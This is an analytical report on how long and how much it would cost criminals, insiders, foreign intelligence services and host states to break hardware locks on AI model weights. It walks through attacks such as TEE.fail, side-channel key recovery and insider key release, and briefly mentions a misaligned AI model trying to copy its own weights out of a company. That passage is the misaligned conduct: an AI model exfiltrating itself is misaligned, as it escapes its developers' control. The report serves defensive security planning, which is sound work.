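Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory came out shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, by the group behind TEE.fail, took less than 45 minutes and $1,000 of hardware to extract a signing key from SGX, Intel's older trusted execution environment. Battering RAM used a cheap device to make two memory addresses refer to the same place while the server was running, which start-up checks could not catch. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the move to DDR5 mattered because it exposed the newest Intel and AMD environments, on which NVIDIA's GPU protection relies.

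An attacker doesn't always need physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, a generation of AMD server processors that went on sale in 2021. The attack recovers the secret from which each processor derives its attestation keys. Those keys depend on the firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret can make an outdated, vulnerable processor look fully updated. The attack took about five years to appear, but it doesn't require a laboratory.

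### What the makers promise

NVIDIA divides physical attacks into "basic" ones, which its protected mode should resist, and "sophisticated" ones, such as opening the package to probe the memory, which it excludes. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed tapping the server's memory wires among the basic attacks and stated a goal that devices used for this "cannot leak data or code".

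NVIDIA relies on technology from Intel and AMD to protect data in the server's memory, but both processor makers promise less than NVIDIA does. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, confirms that the attack also affects the newer Xeon 6 processors and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix.

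Intel and AMD have a reasonable case, because they designed these environments for data centres, where the operator is supposed to keep strangers from attaching devices to the servers. But that does little to protect the weights from a thief who works in the data centre or owns it. The weakness will also last as long as the hardware, because Intel has indicated that no update can change how the processor encrypts memory.

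No 2026 product appears to change these promises. NVIDIA's test of Blackwell Ultra ran on Intel TDX, and its *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* still tells customers to record which processor protection each installation uses.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the new Rubin platform as supporting the protected mode. The Vera Rubin rack uses processors that NVIDIA designed itself, so the Intel and AMD flaws don't automatically carry over to it. However, NVIDIA does not seem to have promised that Rubin will withstand attacks from a well-equipped laboratory.

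An attacker has less to overcome in AMD's and Google's accelerators. AMD can bring its Instinct GPUs inside a server processor's protection over an encrypted link, but elsiejang1 notes that the GPU has no protected region of its own, so an attacker who defeats the processor has no further protection to defeat. VentureBeat reported that AMD prioritised open standards for its Helios rack, which holds 31 terabytes of in-package memory, whereas NVIDIA built confidential computing into every component. Google's TPUv7 has no protected mode, although it checks its own software at start-up and restricts debugging.

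Intel's partial answer is a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A service that releases keys can then refuse a server that a thief is running elsewhere. Use is optional, and Intel had not yet released the tools when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared. The scheme would not stop an attack by the operator itself.

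### What current accelerators lack

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to resist top-priority state operations by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026, after workshops with security staff from the leading developers, it published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In the draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) found that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the server processor's trusted execution environment; the GPU does not control them itself. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

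This dependence on the server processor makes attacks like TEE.fail a serious threat to locked weights. If the GPU made these decisions itself and received its keys directly, a forged statement from the processor would help an attacker much less. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the processor from the parts the owner has to trust, so this approach is at least feasible.

Under the draft standard, accelerators should be able to block the server from accessing their memory, whatever software the server runs. They should also have tamper protection around both the computing cores and the memory, since both handle unencrypted data.

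The accelerator must also resist attacks that don't break the chip. An attacker who controls the server could send the accelerator a series of approved operations that are each harmless but together copy out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest making the accelerator accept operations only in an approved order, or limiting it to larger blocks of code that somebody has checked as a whole.

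Chipmakers have to design most of these features into the silicon before manufacturing, and the features take years to develop. An AI developer can't add them to accelerators it already owns.

### Two estimates for a first break

Nobody has published the cost of breaking an accelerator's lock for the first time, so both ranges are estimates. They assume each specialist costs $300,000 a year and each accelerator $40,000. They leave out the cost of stealing the encrypted copy and of getting into the owner's data centre.

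| Type of accelerator | Case | Specialists | Time | Salaries | Accelerators used up | Laboratory and servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's commercial designs | Easiest | 3 | 3 months | $225,000 | 1 ($40,000) | $35,000 | $300,000 |
| Today's commercial designs | Hardest | 8 | 2 years | $4.8 million | 25 ($1 million) | $1.2 million | $7 million |
| Built to resist physical attack | Easiest | 15 | 18 months | $6.75 million | 50 ($2 million) | $1.25 million | $10 million |
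| Built to resist physical attack | Hardest | 100 | 5 years | $150 million | 500 ($20 million) | $30 million | $200 million |

**Breaking today's commercial designs would take 3 months to 2 years and cost $300,000 to $7 million.** In the easiest case, the attacker goes through the server processor, using cheap equipment. The three-month figure is the time Ledger's small team needed to take control of a modern phone chip. For servers with the affected Intel and AMD processors, the hardest part of the research is already public. The attacker still has to adapt it to one developer's key service, but this may take less than three months if that service makes no extra checks.

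In the hardest case, the key service rejects unfamiliar processors or the owner has closed this route in some other way, so the attacker has to break the GPU. The laboratory budget covers the $250,000 of laser equipment that Ledger Donjon used on the repaired RP2350, 1,000 hours on a rented instrument at $400 an hour, and an eight-GPU server at an assumed $550,000. The two-year estimate is eight times as long as Ledger took, to allow roughly for the in-package memory, the missing documentation and how expensive mistakes are.

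**Breaking an accelerator built to resist physical attack would take 18 months to 5 years and cost $10 million to $200 million.** No such accelerator is on sale, so this range is much less certain. The easiest case assumes that the designers overlook something, as Xilinx and Raspberry Pi both did even though they had planned for attackers.

The hardest case assumes that the chip has no flaw that is cheap to exploit and that it erases its keys when it senses tampering, so the attacker loses a chip in most failed attempts. A team of 100 is the size of a standard state operation (OC4), but the time and cost would make this a top-priority operation. The attack could take longer than five years, since the original Xbox One lasted twelve years before it was broken.

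If a model is installed on the day the chip goes on sale and loses half its value every six months, a thief who breaks a commercial lock would get between 6% and 71% of the model's original value. Breaking a physically resistant lock would yield between 0.1% and 13%. The ranges overlap for attacks that take between 18 months and two years, so a commercial accelerator in a carefully designed system could outlast a resistant one with a hidden flaw.

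## How long would criminals, insiders and foreign intelligence services need?

An outsider starting from nothing would need an estimated three months to two years to break the lock on a commercial accelerator. Many thieves would need less time. A criminal gang can wait until somebody publishes a method, an employee may be able to release the key without touching a chip, and an intelligence service may have broken the chip before the model existed.

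### What each thief has to obtain

A thief needs an encrypted copy of the weights, a working attack method, hardware to run the model, and a provisioned chip, which the owner has set up to decrypt the weights. If an outside service holds the file key, the thief doesn't need the provisioned chip if they can get that service to accept a different machine.

Hardware to run the model is the easiest of these to get. RAND thought a model would still perform decently with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which would shrink a one-terabyte file to about 250 gigabytes. Eight A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. They would cost about $9,200 a month to rent at $1.58 an hour per chip, the top of the price range that Zeoli reported.

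The encrypted copy takes longer because of its size. Copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about three months at one megabit a second. A thief worried about network monitoring will choose a speed closer to the slower one.

A thief can work on all of this at once, so the slowest step largely decides the total time:

T = max(F, D, M) + R

F is the time needed to copy the file, D is the time needed to get a provisioned chip or get past the key service, M is the time needed to finish researching the method after the owner installs the model, and R is the time needed to carry out the attack. Suppose a gang needs two months for the file, one month for the chip, ten months for the method and a week for the attack. Working on the first three at once, it has readable weights after a little over ten months. If the weights lose half their value every six months, 31% is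 left by then. If somebody had already published the method, the gang would need just over two months and 77% would be left.

The estimates below are judgements and apply to today's commercial accelerators. They count from the day the owner installs the model and assume that its value halves every six months. If the thief uses a known method, the time depends mostly on how quickly they can get and copy the file.

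| Thief | Time if the method is new | Value left | Time if the method is known | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone professional (OC2) | Out of reach | None | 1 to 3 months, if the thief can get the file at all | 71% to 89% |
| Crime syndicate (OC3) | 3 to 12 months, through the server processor only | 25% to 71% | 1 to 3 months | 71% to 89% |
| Data-centre technician with outside help | 3 months to 2 years | 6% to 71% | 1 day to 1 month | 89% to nearly 100% |
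| Developer's employee who can release keys | No method needed | Does not apply | 1 day to 1 month | 89% to nearly 100% |
| Chip vendor's employee with outside help | 3 to 12 months, using internal documents | 25% to 71% | 1 to 3 months, using a stolen signing key | 71% to 89% |
| Foreign service, standard operation (OC4) | 3 months to 2 years | 6% to 71% | 1 to 3 months | 71% to 89% |
| Foreign service, top-priority operation (OC5) | 3 to 12 months | 25% to 71% | 1 day to 3 months | 71% to nearly 100% |

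### Criminals

A lone professional hacker has several weeks and about $10,000. That would not buy even one accelerator at the assumed price of $40,000, so the hacker could not be the first to break the chip. The hacker might be able to afford to repeat a published attack, since the TEE.fail attack on server processors needs less than $1,000 of equipment, but would still have to steal the encrypted file from a company that prepares for much more capable attackers.

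A crime syndicate has ten people, several months and $1 million. At the assumed $300,000 a year each, salaries alone for ten chip specialists would use up that budget in four months. Three specialists could work for about a year on the cheap route through the server processor, leaving enough money for one accelerator and $35,000 of other equipment. The syndicate could therefore afford a first break if the developer's key service makes few extra checks.

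Attacking the GPU itself would probably cost too much. The laser equipment and eight-GPU server in the earlier estimate together cost $800,000, which leaves $200,000 for salaries and every chip the team destroys.

Some gangs have more money than this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts campaigns like those of the Conti ransomware group in a tier of $1 million to $10 million. A gang near the top of that tier could pay for an attack on a commercial accelerator at the highest estimated cost, $7 million. Its members may also work for a share of the proceeds instead of a salary.

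Gangs may lack the necessary skills, which are rare but not confined to large organisations. In 2024 RAND thought that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale would learn to defeat the protection in devices such as smartcards and hardware security modules, whose makers expect physical attacks. Since then, a university team has got round NVIDIA's protection with second-hand electronics, and an independent researcher has broken a microcontroller with a home-made laser system.

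#### Waiting for someone else's method

Most gangs would do better to wait for others to find flaws they can use. The people behind the SamSam ransomware attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 using flaws that others had identified between 2010 and 2012. According to RAND, they had reportedly made $5.9 million by 2018. Their victims could have installed updates, but owners of servers with the processor flaws behind TEE.fail can't, because Intel and AMD plan no fix.

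A gang loses little by waiting for an attack method to appear, because it can then attack whichever model is newest. The value of selling access to a stolen model halves every two to five months, so a theft that takes three months leaves 35% to 66% of that value.

If the key service accepts only the developer's own machines, the gang needs a provisioned chip as well as a published method, and it could get one by burglary. RAND cites a data centre in Chicago where robbers incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. But the developer would notice missing accelerators and could set the key service to refuse them, so burglary works only if the stolen chips can open the file without the key service.

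### Who would buy the weights?

If an attack has an even chance of success and the weights' value has a half-life of three and a half months, the middle of the range for selling access, a three-month attack that costs $300,000 breaks even only if the weights were worth about $1.1 million to the gang on the day the owner installed them. For a two-year attack that costs $7 million, they would have to have been worth about $1.6 billion. Both figures leave out the cost of stealing the file. A gang that wants money therefore has good reason to try the three-month attack but very little reason to try the two-year one.

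Nobody knows what a stolen frontier model would sell for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, counts one or perhaps two permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable at the time. Both models appeared online for anyone to download, so neither leak indicates a price.

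A rival company would be an obvious customer but would be taking a serious legal risk. In October 2026, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A company that sells abroad could lose far more from sanctions than it gained from a model that will be out of date within a year or two.

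States have less to fear from the law, and some already work with criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) devotes one of its three sections to cybercrime that directly supports state activity. A state that could break the lock itself would have no reason to pay a gang much more than it would spend doing so. A state without a chip laboratory might pay more.

The gang could also demand a ransom from the developer for not publishing the weights. It would not need to find a buyer, but it would have to break the lock first, because the developer would have little to fear from the release of an encrypted copy. The developer would also have no way to check that the gang had deleted its copies.

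Other criminals and terrorists might want the model too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's reasoning that the groups who would gain most from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as capable of theft as an OC3 group. But these groups might not have to steal the weights themselves. They could buy them from a more capable gang, or download them if the gang publishes them after a developer refuses to pay.

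### Insiders

RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible bribery, extortion and other attacks through people are, but concern about insiders was "an emerging point of consensus". They generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it. Participants in a May 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also put human intelligence gathering at the top of their list of threats, and rated it highly feasible for every class of attacker. That workshop was about research know-how, which people can pass on in conversation. Weights are harder to carry out of the building, but the key that unlocks them is no harder to take than know-how.

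An insider may not realise who is behind a request. According to RAND, a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs. The recruiter might pose as a transparency campaigner to someone who thinks the company should be more open, or as an opponent of the company to someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

#### Three employees compared

**A data-centre technician** can reach the servers but normally does not control the keys. TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system, and a technician may have only the first. The technician therefore depends on accomplices who have a method. Once they have one, the attack is quick. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. RAND gives two precedents for this sort of help. Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at the Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, and a mechanic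 allegedly plugged in the USB device that carried the Stuxnet sabotage program into an Iranian nuclear plant.

**A developer's employee with a say over key release** might need only minutes to get past the lock, because someone who can change the key service's policy does not have to attack a chip. The slowest step is then copying the weights out of the company without setting off an alarm, which could take anything from a day to a month.

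The danger depends on how many people can release the key. Suppose 20 employees can each release it alone, and each has a 1% chance of betraying the company in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 18%. If any release needs two of them, the chance that at least two are disloyal in the same year is 1.7%. These figures assume that employees act independently, but a recruiter may approach several people, and a loyal colleague may approve a request without reading it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that developers must limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

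**A chip vendor's employee** usually has no access to the developer's files but may be able to weaken every lock that uses the vendor's chips. Internal design documents would also shorten a first break, because the two-year estimate for the hardest attack on a commercial GPU includes time lost to missing documentation. If the documents halved the two years, the thief would have the weights after one year, with 25% of their value left instead of 6%.

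Losing a signing key would be worse, because a thief with the key that a vendor uses to approve firmware or certify chips might be able to pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine accelerator. Microsoft suffered a comparable loss when attackers used one of its cryptographic keys to forge login tokens and get into the accounts of dozens of organisations. RAND thinks that only very well-resourced attackers are likely to get secrets of this kind. Vendors can also limit the damage by keeping no copy of each chip's device key after manufacture. A thief with a signing key must still steal the encrypted file, so the table lists one to three months for this attack.

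AI systems may also become insiders. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct form of insider threat. Their draft standard has no measures specific to this threat yet, though they expect defences against states to address much of it. A model that helps write the program that handles the decrypted weights would be in much the same position as a human engineer doing that work.

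#### What real insiders have taken

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and began stealing from it about three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He stole thousands of pages describing the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Prosecutors brought the first charges in March 2024, roughly two years after the thefts began.

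A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still managed to take thousands of confidential pages from Google.

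Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). If courts punished the theft of a frontier model similarly, the penalty would be small compared with what a state could offer. But courts might well be harsher, since each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison.

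A second case is closer to that of the chip vendor's employee. In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three engineers with taking secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other tech companies, some of which allegedly ended up in Iran. No court had then tested the allegations, which appear in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Google detected one of the engineers through its security systems and cut off that person's access in August 2023. Two of the three then allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of computer screens, with about 24 of the pictures taken the night before a flight to Iran.

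Photographing a screen leaves no trace on the company's network, but it is impractical for stealing weights. At an assumed 5,000 characters per screen, a terabyte would take about 400 million photographs. A 256-bit key takes up 64 characters and fits in one, although a well-designed key service never displays it on a screen. A lock therefore makes the weights themselves much harder for an insider to steal, but it also creates a small secret that is worth as much as the weights to anyone who has the encrypted file.

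Criminals already pay employees for access. In TechNadu's *Facing Hardened Defenses vs Easy Incentives*, an interviewee describes corrupt telecoms employees who arrange with data brokers to sell customers' browsing records. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a gang could recruit an insider without an intelligence service's experience.

### Foreign intelligence services

A foreign intelligence service can do everything a criminal gang can, and it usually starts with more of the work done. It has its own computers to run the model, buys accelerators through front companies if it has to, and may already be inside the developer's network. RAND notes that most intrusions by state-level groups go undiscovered for years. Experts judged eight of the 38 attack methods RAND lists to be probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for a state.

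#### Why the next theft costs less

Security specialists often measure a defence by what it costs to defeat. RAND gives the example of pricing a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser at $500,000 to buy or develop. It warns that this method misjudges states, because they build such tools once and use them many times. Each additional operation therefore costs them far less than developing the tools.

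The same reasoning applies to a hardware lock. Suppose a service spends $7 million and two years on a first break, starting when the chip goes on sale. If a developer installs a new model on that chip every six months for six years, eight of the twelve models arrive at or after the break, so the first break costs $875,000 per model. If three developers do this on the same chip, the cost falls to about $290,000 per model. The service would also already have paid for some of its laboratory equipment, which will still be useful for the next generation of chips.

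Most leading services could afford even the full $7 million. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so a first break would take 1% to 2% of one year's spending. The US Department of Defense had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. RAND also cites an FBI director who implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These figures are old or indirect, and few of those hackers would know how to attack a chip. A state's main constraint is probably its supply of chip specialists, since those working on an accelerator are unavailable for other targets, such as a foreign military's radio.

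A standard operation (OC4) has 100 people, a year and $10 million. It could pay for the hardest attack on a commercial accelerator but might run out of time, since that attack takes an estimated two years. Several teams trying different approaches are likely to succeed sooner than one team, but doubling the number of specialists would not halve the time if each experiment depends on the result of the last. A top-priority operation (OC5) can fund many teams at once, so a year seems a reasonable upper limit for a chip that was not built to resist physical attack. The estimate for a chip built to resist such attacks remains 18 months to five years.

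#### What still slows a foreign service

A provisioned chip may be the hardest thing for a foreign service to get, because the developer's accelerators are in a guarded building in another country. The service can recruit a technician or use an agent who already works in the industry. According to RAND, states that often place agents can train them long before choosing a target, because many companies look for the same qualities when hiring. If no suitable agent is in place, getting the chip could take longer than breaking it.

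The need for secrecy also slows the service down. If the developer discovers the theft, it may stop using the chip, and the service would lose a method it could have used on later models. RAND notes that any use of a secret vulnerability risks exposing it. The risk is smaller for an attack on a chip, because the service can carry it out in its own laboratory, where the developer can't see it. The service is most likely to be discovered when it steals the file or gets a chip or a key.

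### Could any system keep out a top-priority state operation for two years?

A model whose value halves every six months keeps 6% of its value after two years, so an owner who could protect the weights for that long would have little to fear from most thieves. A reasonable test is whether the owner would have at least an 80% chance of keeping the weights from an OC5 operation for two years. RAND defines SL5, the security level meant for this attacker, more loosely, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations, with no time limit.

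Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Much of the evidence for their view comes from the history of espionage. The American and German intelligence services secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to dozens of countries' classified information. Disconnecting a network from the internet has not always protected it either. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. One expert told RAND that tests for unintended communications on classified networks find about 300 a year.

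The public record probably understates what these attackers can do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. An owner who defends against every known method may still be vulnerable to one that outsiders discover only ten years later.

The strictest measures would also make it very hard to serve a model to millions of customers or to let researchers work quickly. A developer racing its competitors may therefore adopt weaker versions and call the result secure.

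RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, argues that developers or governments could build SL5 facilities now with proven technologies. Such a facility would only run trained models. It would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect some of them through devices that send data only one way, and use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. An attacker would have far fewer openings than in an ordinary data centre.

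RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, but that judgement was largely about defending an internet-connected system with off-the-shelf products. The proposed facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for general use. Nobody has yet tested a finished facility against a real OC5 operation.

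Thiergart and colleagues partly answer the practical objection. Their standard is mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research. Such a developer would get more value from using a model internally than from selling access, so isolating the model would cost less. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Nevo led RAND's 2024 work, so some of the people who know the obstacles best think the goal is worth pursuing.

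The two sides disagree most about whether several defences fail separately or together. RAND's SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security. If an OC5 operation has an 80% chance of getting through each layer within two years, and the layers are independent, its chance of getting through all eight is about 17%, and the owner just passes the 80% test. If there is also a 10% chance that the attacker finds one person or supplier who can bypass every layer, the overall chance of theft rises to 25%, and the owner fails. Adding more layers would not help much, because the shared weakness would remain.

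People are the most likely shared weakness. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting and call this the strongest feasible private version of government security clearance, but they leave open whether any private system would be enough. Even government vetting did not stop Ana Montes from spying for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade.

The sceptics have the better case for a model that serves the public from today's accelerators. The chips were not built to resist laboratory attacks, and an OC5 team would probably need a year at most to break one. A model in an isolated facility with purpose-built hardware could conceivably have an 80% chance of keeping its weights secure for two years, but that would depend more on the staff and suppliers than on the chip. Two years without a known theft would not prove that the defences had worked, because an intelligence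 service that stole the weights would keep the theft secret.

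## How long would the state that hosts the data centre need?

A host state would probably need one to 18 months to break the lock on today's commercial accelerators, and one to five years on chips designed to resist physical attack. No published estimate appears to exist, so these ranges are based on the earlier ones for foreign intelligence services. A host needs less time than a foreign service of equal skill, mainly because it already has the machines.

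RAND warned that its analysis understates the risk where intelligence services use state power on their own soil, and its scoring method helps explain why. Each score reflects whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of trying. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes extortion, armed break-ins and military takeovers. A foreign state might start a war by sending soldiers into a data centre, but the host state could send police with a court order. The scores for such methods are therefore probably too low for a host state, but RAND did not estimate by how much.

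### What control of the building adds

A foreign thief has to copy the encrypted weights, get a provisioned chip, work out an attack and carry it out. The host state can do the first two on the day it enters the data centre, so it needs further time only to develop and carry out the attack.

The size of the weights file doesn't protect it from the host either. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by a think tank that interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or easily sneak it out over a network, but a host can carry out the storage drives. The size of the chips doesn't matter much to a host, because it can bring its instruments to them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an H100 is small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3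 is much harder to steal.

#### Unlimited time

A host can use attacks that are too slow for anyone else. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. Suppose a chip leaks one bit of a 256-bit file key each day. A spy with a hidden recorder would probably have to give up, but a host could collect the whole key in about eight and a half months. If the weights lose half their value every six months, they would still have 38% of it by then.

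The state would need less than three days if 100 machines used the same key and it could read a different part of the key from each. Changing the key every week would stop the slow version of this attack but not the fast one.

Li describes a similar risk for chips with the weights built into their wiring. Because the weights never change, they produce repeatable patterns of power use, and someone with physical access could recover the weights by measuring those patterns over millions of cycles. An ordinary accelerator also reuses the same weights, but recovering a terabyte of weights this way would take far longer than recovering a key.

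#### Chips to destroy

A large data centre contains thousands of identical accelerators. Suppose an attack works on one chip in 1,000 and destroys the rest. The attacker would need about 2,300 chips for a 90% chance of success. At the assumed price of $40,000 each, a foreign service would have to spend $92 million, and it would still have to get the chips provisioned. A host state that seized the data centre would already have provisioned chips. If its engineers attacked ten a day, they would get through 2,300 in under eight months.

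This is probably close to the limit of what a state could do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that physically editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for highly capable attackers. The paper studies ways to control what a country does with all its AI chips, and a state trying to escape those controls would have to alter a large share of them.

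Stealing weights usually requires tampering with far fewer chips than escaping a licensing restriction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of tamper-resistant devices for enforcing AI agreements, notes that stealing sensitive data might require breaking only one device, while escaping a licensing restriction might require modifying thousands or millions.

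#### Power over people

Brookings says that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies have their own intelligence laws. The host state could order a technician to attach a device to a server and forbid the technician to tell their employer.

That could be enough to use TEE.fail, the published attack on server processors. The company running the data centre always has the physical access the attack needs, and may also control the server's operating system. Checks on a server's identity or location don't help, because the server is genuine and in the approved building.

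These powers mostly end at the border. If the people who control the key service work in another country, the host has to recruit them, hack them or pressure their employer, as a foreign intelligence service would.

### What a domestic chip industry adds

Chipmakers run failure-analysis laboratories to find out why chips don't work, and the instruments in them can also be used to open a chip's package, read its memory or alter its circuits. Ansari puts states with such laboratories in the highest of three tiers of attacker and thinks they could reverse-engineer a whole chip.

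A state without a chip industry can buy or rent the instruments, but experienced people are harder to get. An engineer who has designed a security processor knows where designers tend to put the keys and which checks they tend to neglect.

Governments may also know of weaknesses that the owner doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that stop working without regular authorisation, assumes that a state attacker may know of secret flaws in encryption methods and may have helped design or manufacture the chip.

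#### Influence over supply

A state that helps to make a chip could plant a flaw in it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a protective enclosure that a state deliberately makes vulnerable to one kind of laser attack. They think such flaws may be very hard to rule out. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency weakened two US encryption standards, and add that a weakness in a physical defence might be even harder to spot.

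Ansari considers a planted flaw a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because it spreads through the whole production run. For someone stealing weights, the main benefit is time, since the state knows the method before the first chip goes on sale. Even its first attack takes only as long as a repeat break. But the state has to plan years ahead and get the flaw past the vendor's tests.

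The state doesn't need to make the accelerator itself. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before anyone installs them. A tampered power supply would be a convenient place to measure a chip's power use. A 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, found that many critical data-centre parts come mostly or only from China (described in Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

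South Korea has a different opportunity because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory inside accelerator packages, and that memory holds the weights while the model runs. Both companies know how to test and read their own memory, but they would still have to reach it inside a sealed package without cutting the power.

#### Accelerators to run the model

A host can run the stolen model on the accelerators it has seized, unless the owner or vendor can disable them remotely. It probably wouldn't need spare parts urgently, since the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced only 0.82% of its H100s a year. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run on 16,000 H100s that stopped 466 times in 54 days, often because of faulty hardware, but most faults don't require a new chip.

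Domestic accelerators matter more if the state wants to expand its use of the model. Other countries would probably stop selling it chips after an open seizure, but a state that made its own could still offer the model to its whole government or use it for large-scale AI research.

A chip industry helps less than one might expect with attacking today's accelerators, because the cheapest known attack goes through the server's processor and doesn't need a laboratory. Its laboratories would matter much more if the owner blocked that attack.

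### China, South Korea and the Gulf states

American AI companies have growing reasons to build abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and reported that US companies operated 48% of them. An American operator gives the US government some legal influence over the site, but the host state's police can still enter it.

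The United Arab Emirates already hosts valuable foreign models. Middle East AI News reports in *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* that business and education customers can have OpenAI process their requests only on GPUs inside the country. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists the GPT-5.6 family among the models available this way. Microsoft also provides OpenAI and Anthropic models from its own GPUs there. In 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country and permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

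OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, and IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reports that the UAE's national-security adviser controls G42. The state would therefore need little legal compulsion at any site G42 ran itself.

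In July 2026 the US government lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that Emirati companies can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. It adds that weights may become harder to protect from cyber theft, because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the UAE.

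The UAE has little chip industry of its own and depends heavily on foreign specialists. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI talent studied there, compared with over 50% in Saudi Arabia and over 90% in Israel. This is a problem for a state planning a secret operation, because a foreign engineer can leave the country and talk. Saudi Arabia has more local talent and has begun receiving advanced NVIDIA chips, but OpenAI does not list it as a place where its models run.

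**South Korea** may soon have both the laboratories and the models. Samsung, Taiwan's TSMC and America's Intel are the three companies that dominate the manufacture of advanced logic chips. Yoo (2026) reports that OpenAI stores some customers' data in South Korea, is trying to secure enough computing power to run its models there, and is working with Samsung on next-generation chips. South Korea is a close American ally with a lot to lose, so it has much less reason to attack than its capabilities alone would suggest.

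China has chip designers, including Huawei, which makes its own accelerators. Its manufacturers still lag behind TSMC, but a state can take a chip apart without being able to make one. The university team in Berlin and the engineers at Ledger broke chips that other companies had made.

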